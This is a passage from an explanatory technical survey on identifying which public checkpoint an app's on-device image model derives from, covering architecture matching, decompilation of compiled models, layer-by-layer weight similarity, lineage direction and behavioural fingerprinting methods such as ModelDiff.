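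DARA may be less accurate on an unknown app model than it was in this test. It always chooses one of the types it learned, so it would mislabel a model of any other type. Many of the test models probably also had the same layers as closely related models in the training data. The test used models from Hugging Face, not files from apps. Converting a model for an app removes common layer pairs, such as a convolution followed by normalization, so an investigator would need to train the classifier on converted models.

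A sequence score can also drop when the network hasn't changed, because two programs can list its parallel branches in different orders. DARA avoids this by hashing each layer together with everything after it, then sorting the layers by hash. The same graph then always produces the same order, whatever its layers are named.

An investigator could also use such hashes to check whether two graphs are identical. However, a new head would change the hash of every layer in the backbone, because they all lead to it. Removing the heads first or computing the hashes from the input end would work better.

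#### Comparing repeated blocks

Large networks usually repeat a few blocks many times. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, for example, have graphs of different sizes but the same block design. *Neural Architecture Retrieval* (Pei, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this repetition to search a collection of 12,517 real architectures. The method labels each operation according to its neighbours and repeats the labelling so that each label covers a wider area. Label sequences that occur several times mark the repeated blocks, or motifs. The method then shrinks the graph by replacing each motif with a single node and converts the smaller graph into a vector. It ranks the known architectures by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the query's.

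Each query scores 1 if the first correct result is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on. The method averaged 0.825 within the top 20 results, against 0.737 and 0.756 for two standard graph methods. On a measure that takes all the correct results into account, it scored 0.593, slightly below the 0.598 of one standard method.

Pei and colleagues counted a result as correct if it had the same family label as the query, and they took these labels from text hints such as "roberta". The scores therefore measure how well the method finds related designs, not whether it can tell ResNet-50 from ResNet-101. This makes the method useful for choosing candidates when the architecture is unfamiliar. For the final comparison, an investigator needs the exact number of blocks and the width of each layer, which are easy to read from the file.

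### Recovering the structure of a compiled model

All these methods need a readable graph. Some developers compile the network into machine code with a tool such as TVM or GLOW. The resulting program contains a function for each operator but no list of layers, so the investigator has to reconstruct it.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) automates this in three steps. The first is to identify what each function does. Programs compiled with TVM contain checks on the dimensions of a function's inputs and outputs, which narrow down the possible operators. A language model, GPT-4o, then reads the decompiled code and chooses among the remaining operators.

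The second step recovers settings that the code does not state directly. For a convolution, the sizes must satisfy

output = ⌊(input + 2 × padding − kernel) / stride⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. NeuroDeX tries values for the stride and padding, starting with the smallest, until the equation holds. MobileNet's first convolution turns a 224 × 224 picture into a 112 × 112 grid with a 3 × 3 kernel. A stride of 1 would need negative padding. A stride of 2 with padding of 1 works, because 223 / 2 rounds down to 111 and adding 1 gives 112.

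In the third step, NeuroDeX runs the program on any valid input and records the memory addresses that each function uses. If one function's output address is another's input address, the two operators are connected. The same run also exposes the addresses of the weights, so the investigator can extract them for later comparison.

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 compiled programs made from 12 common networks. It correctly identified 99.22% of operator types in TVM programs and 97.62% in GLOW programs. The paper also compares NeuroDeX with an earlier tool, BTD, on six TVM-compiled versions of MobileNetV2. NeuroDeX identified every operator type in all six, while BTD identified between 3% and 43% of the operators in versions compiled with full optimization. The NeuroDeX team ran this comparison themselves, and they retrained BTD after finding that some of its training data also appeared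 in its test data.

These figures suggest that compiling a model no longer does much to hide its architecture, at least for well-known networks. Models are harder to recover from quantized programs. For eight such programs, the recovered models gave the same top answer as the original only 72% of the time on average. Much of the difficulty is in recovering the scale of the weights, which matters more for comparing weights later than for matching the layer structure.

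### From the architecture to the checkpoint

A close structural match is strong evidence of the architecture, because two developers are unlikely to independently choose the same 66 layers with the same widths and connections. But a match can't distinguish between checkpoints that share an architecture, such as the seven MobileNetV2 candidates at width 1.0.

The same limit affected DARA, which confused two families of speech models, wav2vec2 and UniSpeech. Jiang and colleagues attribute the confusion to their shared implementation. Comparing the graphs more carefully would not separate two models whose graphs are identical. Structural matches in apps have a similar limit. Both surveys call their matches fine-tuned models, but only six of the 43 matches in the 2021 survey shared more than 95% of their parameters with the public model. The other 37 may be heavily retrained descendants, or they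 may have started from a different checkpoint.

Layer structure is more decisive for ruling candidates out than for confirming them. If an app model's backbone has wider layers than a candidate's, the developer can't have just retrained that candidate, because the candidate's weights would not fit. A narrower backbone is weaker evidence against the candidate, because the developer could have pruned channels.

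In rare cases, the layer structure can point to a single checkpoint. An unusual architecture may have only one public set of weights, or the app model may still have tensor names that only one publisher uses. Even then, the developer could have copied the code and trained the network from scratch, so the investigator has to compare the weights.

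## Comparing the weights

To choose between candidates that share an architecture, the investigator compares the app model's weights with each candidate's, layer by layer. If the developer froze part of the backbone, some weights will exactly match those of the source model. If the developer retrained everything, hardly any will match exactly, and the investigator has to judge whether the weights are closer than they would be by chance.

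### Counting identical layers

Huang and colleagues and Huang and Chen use the same score for weights. They pair the layers of two models by position and subtract one layer's weights from the other's. A layer counts as true (T) if every difference is zero and as false (F) otherwise. Then

score = (longest unbroken run of T) / (number of layers compared).

In Huang and Chen's MobileNetV2 example, head-only training leaves 154 consecutive layers out of 156 unchanged, so the score is 98.72%.

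The run also shows which layers the developer retrained, because it ends at the first layer that changed. If the developer had used the tutorial's partial fine-tuning, the run would end after layer 100 and the score would be 100/156, or 64.1%. Huang and Chen use the score to tell head-only training from fine-tuning. In their experiments, they unfroze between 0 and 60 backbone layers of MobileNetV2, for which the formula gives scores from 98.7% down to 60.3%.

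Identical layers are very strong evidence that two models share an origin. Two separate training runs have practically no chance of producing the same thousands of 32-bit values. One large matching layer is therefore enough, provided its values came from training. Biases still at their starting value of zero could match in any two networks.

Huang and colleagues also altered pictures to fool the public checkpoint and tried them on ten app models. The higher a model's weight score, the more often the pictures fooled it too, with a correlation of 0.93. Ten models is a small sample, though, and the two with scores above 95% account for much of the correlation.

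### Where the longest run misleads

Suppose a comparison of ten layers gives

T T F T T T T T F F.

The longest run of identical layers is five, from the fourth to the eighth, so the score is 0.5, even though seven of the ten layers are identical. The mismatch in the third layer might only mean that its normalization statistics changed before the converter folded them into the weights. Someone who saw only the score could conclude that the developer had retrained half the network. It is better to keep the whole sequence and report both the share of identical layers (here 0.7) and the positions of the mismatches.

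Pairing layers by position causes another problem when the app model has an added layer. If a 66-layer model gains one after the twentieth, every later layer is compared with its neighbour instead of its counterpart, and the score drops to about 30% even though all the original weights are still there. The structural comparison already shows which layers correspond, so the investigator should use that pairing.

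The score also counts every layer equally. In MobileNetV2 at width 1.0, the first convolution has 864 weights and the last one in the backbone has 409,600. The share of identical weights is therefore worth reporting next to the share of identical layers.

None of these corrections helps with full fine-tuning. At each training step, the basic method changes a weight w to

w − learning rate × gradient.

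If a weight is 0.1, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is the Keras guide's 0.00001, one training step changes the weight to 0.099995. The network behaves almost exactly as before, but the layer is no longer identical. After that step, nearly every layer that has weights counts as a mismatch. Only layers without weights, such as activations, still match, because they have nothing to subtract. The longest run of matching layers is then very short and the score is close to zero, as it would be for an unrelated checkpoint.

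### Measuring how close two layers are

Graded measures can tell a small change from a complete mismatch. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of weights, a and b:

cosine = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Relative distance compares the size of the change with the size of the original:

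relative distance = ‖b − a‖ / ‖a‖.

Suppose four weights in the candidate are (0.40, −0.12, 0.05, 0.31) and the same four in the app model are (0.41, −0.11, 0.05, 0.30). Only the third entry is equal, so the exact test fails. But the dot product is 0.2727 and the lengths are about 0.5225 and 0.5222, so the cosine is about 0.999. The other three entries each differ by 0.01, so the relative distance is about 3.3%. By both measures, the weights have changed very little.

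Scaling a channel changes its relative distance but not its cosine. For example, if folded normalization has multiplied a channel by 2.4, the cosine is still 1 but the relative distance is 140%. Relative distance is therefore useful only when the candidate has gone through the same conversion.

Plotting these values from the first layer to the last shows how the developer probably trained the model:

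| History of the app model | Identical layers | Cosine for each channel |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only training | the whole backbone | 1 throughout the backbone |
| Partial fine-tuning | up to the first retrained layer | 1 up to there, then usually high |
| Full fine-tuning | almost none | usually high throughout |
| Trained separately | almost none | close to the level for unrelated models |

These are the patterns to expect after a clean conversion. The similarity between a fine-tuned layer and its pretrained original depends on how long the developer trained and at what learning rate, so the investigator also needs to know how similar unrelated layers are for comparison.

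### The chance level

For two random directions in n dimensions, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 1/√n. If the axes are turned so that the first lies along one direction, the cosine is the first coordinate of a vector of length 1 in the other direction. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because the direction is random, so each averages 1/n. The standard deviation of the cosine is the square root of 1/n.

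The number of weights therefore makes a big difference, as these examples from MobileNetV2 at width 1.0 show:

| Weights compared | n | Standard deviation of a random cosine |
|---|---|---|
| One 3 × 3 filter that covers a single channel | 9 | 0.33 |
| One filter of the first convolution | 27 | 0.19 |
| The whole first convolution | 864 | 0.034 |
| The whole last convolution | 409,600 | 0.0016 |

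A cosine similarity of 0.3 between two 3 × 3 filters could easily arise by chance, but two random vectors with as many weights as the last convolution would almost never reach it.

Trained weights, however, are not random directions. The scales in a normalization layer are usually positive. If one network has scales (1.2, 0.8, 1.0) and another has (0.9, 1.1, 1.0), their cosine is about 0.97 because all the entries are positive and close to 1, even though one has its largest value where the other has its smallest. Convolution weights can also favour certain directions. Many image networks learn edge and colour detectors in their first layer, and the weights in a filter may have an average well away from zero.

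The investigator needs reference models, networks with the same architecture that are known to be unrelated to the candidate. If the candidate is a TensorFlow MobileNetV2, the torchvision versions are an obvious choice. The investigator converts each reference in the same way as the candidate and compares it with the app model layer by layer. A cosine of 0.4 in some layer is good evidence for the candidate if the references score around 0.02 there, but no evidence if they also score 0.4. TensorFlow's other MobileNetV2 checkpoints would be risky references unless the investigator knows that Google trained them separately.

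In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) took three unrelated vision transformers (ViTs), image networks that use the transformer design better known from language models. They averaged the weights of each pair, fine-tuned five models from each average, and compared these models with descendants of each original ViT. The average cosine similarity was between 0.847 and 0.976 for descendants of the parent that dominated the mix, between 0.192 and 0.524 for descendants of the other parent, and between −0.001 and −0.0002 for descendants of the ViT that was not a parent.

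A ViT of this size has about 85.5 million weights, so cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.0001. Two of the three cosines between unrelated models were around −0.001. If the cosines cover all the weights, that is roughly nine standard deviations from zero, so the formula is not exact even here. This hardly matters, because 0.192 is so much larger than 0.001. Over a whole network, a cosine of 0.2 can be overwhelming evidence that two models are related.

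### Why separately trained networks don't line up

It may seem odd that two networks with the same architecture and the same training data end up with cosines near zero. The main reason is that the order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary. (In a convolution, each output channel plays the part of a neuron.)

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we swap them, and swap the weights that the next layer applies to them, the network computes the same function. But the layer's weights have changed from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0), and the cosine between these lists is 0. The channels in a 32-channel layer can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. Training starts from random numbers, so it is a matter of chance which channel ends up detecting, say, red edges.

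The scale of a neuron's weights is arbitrary too. The ReLU activation replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so doubling its input doubles its output. We can therefore double a neuron's incoming weights and bias, halve its outgoing weights, and get the same function. The relative distance between the original and doubled incoming weights would be 100%. MobileNet's ReLU6 also caps values at 6, so this rescaling preserves the function exactly only for neurons that stay below the cap.

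Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights but normally leaves its neurons in their original order, so channel 17 of the app model is still recognisably channel 17 of the base. Horwitz and colleagues cite earlier research finding that separately trained networks become similar only after someone reorders their neurons, while models fine-tuned from the same starting weights tend to stay close to them. The investigator can therefore compare an ordinary app model's weights directly with those of a candidate base, and can count the matching order as part of the evidence.

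#### Comparing models whose neurons have moved

If someone has reordered the channels, the investigator has to match them first. The investigator usually computes the cosine between every channel in one model's layer and every channel in the corresponding layer of the other, which takes 1,024 cosines for 32 channels. A standard assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The investigator applies the same reordering to the next layer's inputs before matching that layer's channels. If the network adds the outputs of two layers together, as MobileNetV2 and ResNet do, those layers must use the same order.

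The investigator can put both models on a common scale by rescaling each channel, working from the first layer to the last. This means dividing the channel's incoming weights and bias by the length of the incoming weight vector, then multiplying its outgoing weights by the same amount. The result is only approximate if the models use ReLU6.

Matching makes unrelated models look more alike because it searches for the best pairs. In the first convolution, the cosine similarity between a filter and a random one has a standard deviation of 0.19, but the highest of 32 such similarities is typically almost 0.4. The comparison is therefore fair only if the reference models go through the same matching as the candidate.

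#### Using the order as a test

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the order of the neurons to test statistically whether two models are related. In the simplest version, they shuffle one model's neurons 99 times and measure its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. If the real order gives a higher similarity than all 99 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that an unrelated pair would produce this result only one time in a hundred.

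A faster version matches the two models' neurons by cosine similarity and checks whether each neuron pairs with the one in the same position. The pairing stays close to the original order for related models and is random for unrelated ones. The test computes a p-value for each layer from this agreement, then combines the p-values across layers. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 language models with the same architecture, and it detected all 69 related pairs.

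The shuffled copies serve as reference models that need no training. They have the same weights as the real model, so they share any bias towards positive values or common filter shapes. Zhu and colleagues report that earlier researchers had considered raw distance unreliable, because some related models were further apart than unrelated ones. Comparing each distance with those of the shuffled copies separated the related models from the unrelated ones. Convolution channels are also interchangeable at the start of training, so the method should work for image models, but the published tests are on language models.

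Training on the same data did not produce false matches. Zhu and colleagues trained two networks with the same recipe and data but different random starts, and applied four tests at four points during training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

Reordering the neurons after fine-tuning defeats this test, because a related model's neurons are then in a random order too. The more robust version matches the neurons twice, each time using a different set of numbers, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Any reordering must change both sets in the same way. In a convolutional network, a channel's incoming and outgoing weights might serve as the two sets, though this would need testing.

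### Recovering the ancestry of image models

Several research groups have tried to recover the parents of image models they fine-tuned themselves, so that they knew the true answers. In their main experiment on full fine-tuning, Horwitz and colleagues started with five unrelated public ViT checkpoints that share one architecture. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on four tasks, then fine-tuned each resulting model on four more, which gave five families of 21 models each. They measured the distance between two models by averaging the Euclidean distances between the weights of corresponding layers.

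Using these distances alone, a standard clustering program sorted all 105 models into the right families. The app investigator faces a similar problem when several public checkpoints fit the architecture but only one is the true base. The models were fine-tuned at learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.009, at least 20 times the Keras guide's rate, although rates are not directly comparable between training methods. Full fine-tuning reduces the exact score to almost zero, but here the distances still revealed the base.

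The test was easier than a real investigation in that all five base models were included and the program was given the number of families. An investigator doesn't know whether the true base is among the candidates, so they have to use reference models to set a threshold. The comparison is quick, though. Horwitz and colleagues found that the weights of a single layer were enough for the clustering.

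#### Predicting the effect of fine-tuning

In *Neural Lineage*, Yu and Wang (2024) tested smaller networks. They fully fine-tuned seven ImageNet-trained ResNet18 checkpoints on other image datasets, with an average of 204 fine-tuned models for each dataset and architecture. The task was to identify which of the seven checkpoints each model came from, which random guessing would get right 14% of the time.

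They first gave the same pictures to the parent and the child and compared the responses. The simplest distance found the right parent for 89% to 99% of the models, depending on the collection. They then added information from the weights, by estimating what the parent's output would be after fine-tuning:

estimated output = parent's output + parent's gradient × (child's weights − parent's weights).

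The gradient shows how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the candidate is the right parent, the estimate should be close to the child's real output. Otherwise, the difference in weights is unrelated to the gradient, so the correction does not help. This method raised accuracy to 95–99%. It can work with a TFLite model because it needs gradients only for the public candidate.

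However, the method needs the pictures the developer used for fine-tuning. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) calls this requirement impractical, because a malicious publisher is unlikely to disclose the pictures. An investigator could collect similar pictures using the app's labels, but might get less accurate results. Accuracy also fell as Yu and Wang raised the learning rate or trained for longer.

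Yu and Wang also tried similarity measures designed to ignore rotations of a network's features. One of these, centered kernel alignment, identified the right parent for only 46% to 76% of the models. They suggest that such measures remove the differences that reveal the parent. This is a good reason to compare the models directly first and allow for reordering only if that fails.

An app model may combine parts of several public networks, so the investigator should look at the scores for each layer before averaging them. Yu and Wang built one such model by joining layers from different ViTs and fine-tuning the result. In this single example, their detector, a network trained to recognise parent models from weights and features, found the source of every transformer layer.

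#### Missing parents and siblings

The developer may have started from a model that was already a fine-tuned version of a public checkpoint. If that intermediate model is private, the investigator may still be able to identify the original checkpoint. Yu and Wang fine-tuned their ResNet18 models in three successive rounds, using a different dataset each time. The gradient method identified the original checkpoint for 98.9% of the models after one round, 97.0% after two and 96.8% after three.

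A sibling, another model made from the same base, is harder to rule out. Suppose two developers each move the base model's weights by a distance d, in unrelated directions. Each model is then d from the base but √2 × d (about 1.41d) from the other. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT three times with different random seeds, all three models were closer to their base than to one another.

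The nearest candidate is therefore likely to be the parent, if the parent is in the candidate set. If it isn't, a sibling may rank first, with a much higher similarity than any unrelated model. Investigators often can't catch this mistake from the documentation. Horwitz and colleagues examined more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face and estimated that about 60% had no description or one with no useful information about their origin. Comparing the candidates with one another also helps, since a close pair suggests a shared ancestor.

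Some methods avoid the problem by assuming that every intermediate model is available, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) does for language models. This assumption is unlikely to hold for apps, because developers have little reason to publish intermediate versions.

### Which model came first

Cosine similarity and the distance between two models are the same whichever model comes first, so they can show that two models are related but not which one is the parent. The 2024 study by Yu and Wang keeps the possible parents and the children in separate groups, so it doesn't have to determine the direction. An investigator who compares an app's model with a well-known Google checkpoint such as MobileNetV2 can usually assume the checkpoint is the parent, since Google is unlikely to have derived it from the app's model. The direction is less obvious if the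 candidate is an anonymous upload or a model from another app.

#### Outliers in the weights

Horwitz and colleagues look for the direction in the number of extreme weights. They measure this with kurtosis, which for the weights w of a layer with mean μ is

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)².

Kurtosis raises each weight's deviation from the mean to the fourth power, so outliers count heavily. In experiments, it rose while a network was trained on a broad task and fell during fine-tuning for a narrow one. The proposed explanation is that a narrow task needs less variety in the weights. If the later training was for a narrow task, the likely parent of two related models is therefore the one with the higher total kurtosis.

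In the experiment with five ViT families, comparing weights recovered 94% of the parent–child links, counting a link as correct only if its direction was right. All the mistakes were in two families where kurtosis gave the wrong direction. The method also recovered every link in a family of 21 ResNet-50 models, but only 79% in a deeper ViT family of 121 models.

The method depends on knowing what kind of training took place. Horwitz and colleagues had to reverse the rule for five successive versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, because each version was a further step in general training. They then recovered all but one of the links between the versions. Most app developers retrain for a narrow task, so it is reasonable to assume the normal rule holds for an app model.

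#### The overall size of the weights

Yu and Wang (2025) argue in *Neural Phylogeny* that training tends to increase the norm of a model's weights, taken together as one vector, so the parent should have the smaller norm. They confirmed the increase in eight ResNet18 networks, during both the original training and fine-tuning. For parent–child pairs of public Stable Diffusion models, this rule correctly identified the parent 95% to 97% of the time. It did worse on language models and was right only 58% of the time for Llama 3.

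They then mixed parents and children together and tried to find every link and its direction from the weights alone. One approach combined the length rule with standard clustering. The other trained a detector on 70% of the children and tested it on children it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four picture collections, using the best clustering method in each case:

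| Retrained on | ResNet18, clustering | ResNet18, detector | ViT-Tiny, clustering | ViT-Tiny, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 29% | 83% | 48% | 68% |
| EMNIST (letters) | 43% | 88% | 72% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 84% | 90% | 74% | 89% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 72% | 88% | 71% | 72% |

The detector had an advantage because it was trained on other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained models. An investigator would have to fine-tune many copies of each candidate before training such a detector. That is feasible for a handful of MobileNets but not for a large candidate set.

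In tests on public Stable Diffusion models, Yu and Wang's detector correctly determined whether two models were related in every case. For 97% to 99% of the related pairs, it also correctly identified which model was derived from the other.

The two direction rules appear to conflict. Horwitz and colleagues also tried variance as a sign of direction, but found that it did not change consistently during fine-tuning. When weights average close to zero, as they often do, their variance rises and falls with the length of the list, so the length rule might also have failed on the same ViTs. Both results may be correct, because the studies used different networks and training settings, and Yu and Wang apply their rule to a subset of the weights chosen with the help of known examples. But neither rule is reliable enough to establish the direction for a single app model.

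Folded normalization can also make both rules give wrong results, because it changes the length and the kurtosis even without training. The investigator should convert the candidate before applying either rule.

#### Evidence from outside the weights

If the backbone stayed frozen, its weights are the same in both models and neither rule applies. Dates are then more useful. Hugging Face's version history may show that the checkpoint was public before the first app release that contained the model.

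The file formats can also help, because nobody can uniquely undo the folding in a converted app model. If converting the checkpoint reproduces the app model's backbone exactly, the checkpoint is very unlikely to have come from the app's file. The app's developer could still have started from a different copy of the same weights.

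## Comparing behaviour on chosen inputs

When the investigator can't compare weights, or the comparison is inconclusive, they can run the app model and the candidate on the same inputs and compare their responses. They look for a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern of responses that a base model shares with its descendants but not with unrelated models. Comparing weights requires reading them and pairing up the layers, but some apps keep their model encrypted until it runs, and a distilled model may have different layers from the network it imitates. Even readable weights can give an unclear result, for example if the app model is only slightly closer to the candidate than the reference models are.

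Researchers designed most of these methods for remote services. *LiteGuard* (2026) describes the usual case, in which someone steals a model and offers it through an API, so the owner can only send it queries. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021), Chen, Shen and colleagues assume even less access, with a service that reveals only its top answer and an investigator who wants to send few queries to save money and avoid attention.

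An investigator with a working TFLite file has a much easier task because they can run it on their own computer as often as they like, and an image classifier usually outputs a score for every class. The harder cases are mainly those where the model stays encrypted and the investigator has to feed pictures through the app, which may display only the top answer.

The lack of gradients in a TFLite file matters little here, because the investigator designs the inputs with those of the public candidate.

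### ModelDiff: comparing reactions to small changes

ModelDiff, the 2021 method from Li and colleagues, compares how strongly two models react to the same small changes in a picture. The investigator starts with ordinary pictures and adds a slight perturbation to each one, chosen to change the candidate's output a lot. They then run the ordinary and the perturbed picture through a model and calculate

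distance = 1 − cosine(output for the ordinary picture, output for the perturbed picture).

Suppose an app model with three classes gives the scores (0.9, 0.1, 0) for an ordinary picture and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the perturbed version. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is 0.23, so the distance is 0.77, which is a strong reaction. A distance near 0 would mean the perturbation had almost no effect.

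Each pair of pictures gives one distance. Li and colleagues call the list of these distances a decision distance vector. The investigator calculates one vector for the candidate and one for the app model, using the same pictures, and takes the cosine between the two vectors as the similarity score. With three pairs, the results might look like this:

| Model | Distance for pair 1 | Distance for pair 2 | Distance for pair 3 | Cosine with the base |
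|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Descendant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.39 |

The base model and its descendant both react most to the first pair and least to the second. The unrelated model does the opposite.

An unrelated model can also get a high score. The distances are never negative, so the cosine between two vectors of distances can't be negative either. In this example, a model with the same distance for every pair, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), would score 0.85 against the base. The investigator therefore needs reference models here too.

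#### Why the classes need not match

An app model that recognises three traffic signs has no output that corresponds to "goldfish" in its base model, so comparing the two models' outputs directly makes no sense. ModelDiff avoids this problem by measuring the distance between a single model's outputs for each pair of inputs. Each model gets a vector of these distances, which has the same length whether the model has 1,000 classes or three.

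#### Why ordinary pictures are not enough

Two competent image classifiers respond to ordinary pictures in much the same way, even if their developers trained them separately. Li and colleagues give the example of cats and dogs. Each classifier produces similar outputs for two pictures of cats and different outputs for a cat and a dog, so the distance between outputs is close to zero for the first pair and large for the second. These distances reflect what cats and dogs look like, and provide little evidence of where the weights came from.

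Perturbed pictures are more informative because they lie near the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers. Separately trained networks tend to have different flaws in this boundary. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning adjusts the boundary to the new task without moving it very far, so the fine-tuned model keeps many of the original's flaws.

They choose perturbations that score well on

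quality = average change in the output + 0.5 × average difference between the perturbed pictures' outputs.

The second term keeps the pictures varied. Without it, every perturbation might push the candidate towards the same class and so test only a small part of the boundary.

Li and colleagues measured how much each choice matters on 84 pairs of models in which one came directly from the other. The table gives the share of the standard method's correctness that each variant reached:

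| Variant | Correctness compared with the standard method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 61% |
| Perturbed pictures only | 86% |
| Pairs made from random noise | 59% |
| Pairs made from pictures of unrelated subjects | 100% |
| No attempt to keep the pictures varied | 75% |

The result for unrelated subjects means that an investigator examining a skin-cancer app doesn't need medical pictures and can start from any general collection of photos.

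A candidate model taken from another app may have no usable gradients. In that case, Li and colleagues change pixels at random and keep the changes that improve the quality score. Between 20,000 and 60,000 such steps took one to three hours and gave 70% to 80% correctness, compared with 91.7% for the standard method on their whole benchmark. Further steps made the results worse, because the perturbations began to work on unrelated models too.

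#### The test on 35 app models

Li and colleagues also tried ModelDiff on real apps. They searched 20,000 popular Google Play apps and found 149 that contained a TFLite model. They used the ImageNet-trained MobileNetV2 from Keras as the candidate and excluded models with a different input shape, which left 35.

ModelDiff produced a vector for each of the 35 models. Nobody knew where the models really came from, so the researchers could check the results only against file names. When they plotted the vectors on a two-dimensional map, the models with "MobileNet" in their file names lay close to one another.

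This shows that the method runs on real TFLite files, but file names are too unreliable to confirm that it finds the right base. The 35 files also contained weights, and comparing their layers with the Keras checkpoint would have been a much firmer check, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison.

Excluding models with a different input shape may also have removed some true descendants, because a developer can easily change the input size of a MobileNet checkpoint. Li and colleagues consider it unlikely that a model descends from one with a different input shape. To compare a model whose input size may have been changed, the investigator can load the public checkpoint at the app model's input size and design the pictures at that size.

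The investigator also needs to scale pixel values the way the app does. Otherwise the app model receives images unlike its training data, and the investigator can learn little from its outputs. If the app model accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 255, the perturbation has to be large enough that rounding doesn't erase it.

### Teacher model fingerprinting: different pictures, same features

Chen and colleagues test the backbone more directly. For each candidate (or "teacher"), they make pairs of pictures that look different but produce nearly the same features in that candidate's backbone. If the app model has the same backbone, its head receives nearly the same features for both pictures and should give them the same label, whatever its classes are. An unrelated backbone will usually produce different features for the two pictures, so the labels should agree less often.

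#### Making the pairs

The investigator takes an ordinary picture x, called the probe, and looks for a synthetic picture x′ that minimises

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖.

Here F is the candidate's backbone, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists of features. The pixel values of x′ have to stay between 0 and 255. Chen and colleagues ensure this by writing each pixel as

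127.5 × (tanh(w) + 1)

and adjusting w instead of the pixel. The function tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays in the allowed range whatever w is.

The search begins with w = 0, a uniform grey picture, and makes 30,000 small adjustments. The finished picture looks like an abstract noisy pattern to a person. Chen and colleagues then round the pixels to whole numbers and check that the full candidate, with its own head, still gives the probe and the synthetic picture the same label. If it doesn't, they discard the synthetic picture and make another. This requires only the public candidate, and the investigator can reuse the finished pairs on any number of app models.

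#### Counting the matches

The investigator runs the app model on both pictures in each pair and calculates

matching proportion = pairs with two identical labels / all pairs.

The investigator calculates the proportion of matching pairs for each candidate, using the pairs made for that candidate, and chooses the candidate with the highest proportion. For example, if the pairs made for MobileNetV2 match 84% of the time and those made for ResNet18 match 12% of the time, the investigator would choose MobileNetV2.

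The highest proportion must also reach a minimum. For an app model with c classes, Chen and colleagues use

threshold = max(1.5/c, 0.3).

If no candidate reaches the threshold, Chen and colleagues conclude that the base model isn't among the candidates. A model that chose labels evenly and at random would match on 1/c of the pairs, where c is the number of classes. For two to four classes, the threshold is 50% higher than that, which gives 0.75 for two classes, 0.5 for three and 0.375 for four. For five or more, the threshold is 0.3, which they chose by testing models they had retrained on pictures of clothing.

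#### Results with frozen backbones

Chen and colleagues trained 126 image classifiers from seven public checkpoints. They used six image datasets, from handwritten digits to celebrity faces, and put three different heads on each backbone, keeping the backbones frozen. With 100 pairs per candidate, the method identified the right checkpoint for all 126 classifiers, using only the top answer, as an app would return it, without scores.

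The next table shows how the number of pairs and the choice of probes affected the result:

| Pairs per candidate | Correct with photos as probes | Correct with random noise as probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 97.6% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 62.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 65.1% |

Fifty pairs for each of seven candidates amount to 700 pictures, which a phone-sized model can process quickly on an ordinary computer. Noise pictures work badly as probes because the classifiers often gave nearly all of them the same label. Probes that resemble the app's own pictures produce more varied labels. Photos of everyday scenes were enough in this test, so the investigator doesn't need the developer's training data.

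The perfect score is less impressive for someone who can read the app model's layers, because layer structure alone would separate most of the seven candidates. These were MobileNetV2, ResNet18, DenseNet121, VGG16, VGG19 and two versions of AlexNet, one from PyTorch and one from another collection called PyTorchCV. Only the two AlexNets have the same architecture, according to Chen and colleagues. The method told them apart every time, but they are just one pair of checkpoints.

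In another, much harder experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three of the checkpoints to plant a backdoor in them, then trained classifiers from both the clean and the altered versions. With all six versions as candidates, the method identified the right one for 19 of 27 classifiers from altered checkpoints and 15 of 27 from clean ones. Always finding the right pair of versions and then guessing between the two would give about 13 or 14 of each 27. A security team that needs to know whether an app contains the backdoored version should therefore compare weights if it can. If the backbone was frozen, the layers that differ between the two versions would show which one the app contains.

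#### Shortened and fine-tuned backbones

A developer may keep only the early part of a public backbone. To test this case, Chen and colleagues divided each network into blocks and removed some from the end before adding the new head. They didn't give the method the number of remaining blocks, so it had to try pairs made for different cutting points. It was still right for all 126 classifiers with the last block removed, but for 83 (65.87%) with the last two removed.

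This happens because the remaining layers detect simpler features. A synthetic picture can produce the same simple features as the probe only by looking a lot like it. Any network will often give two similar-looking pictures the same label, so the pairs no longer distinguish one candidate from another. An investigator who can read the layer structure at least knows where the developer cut the backbone and can make pairs for that point only.

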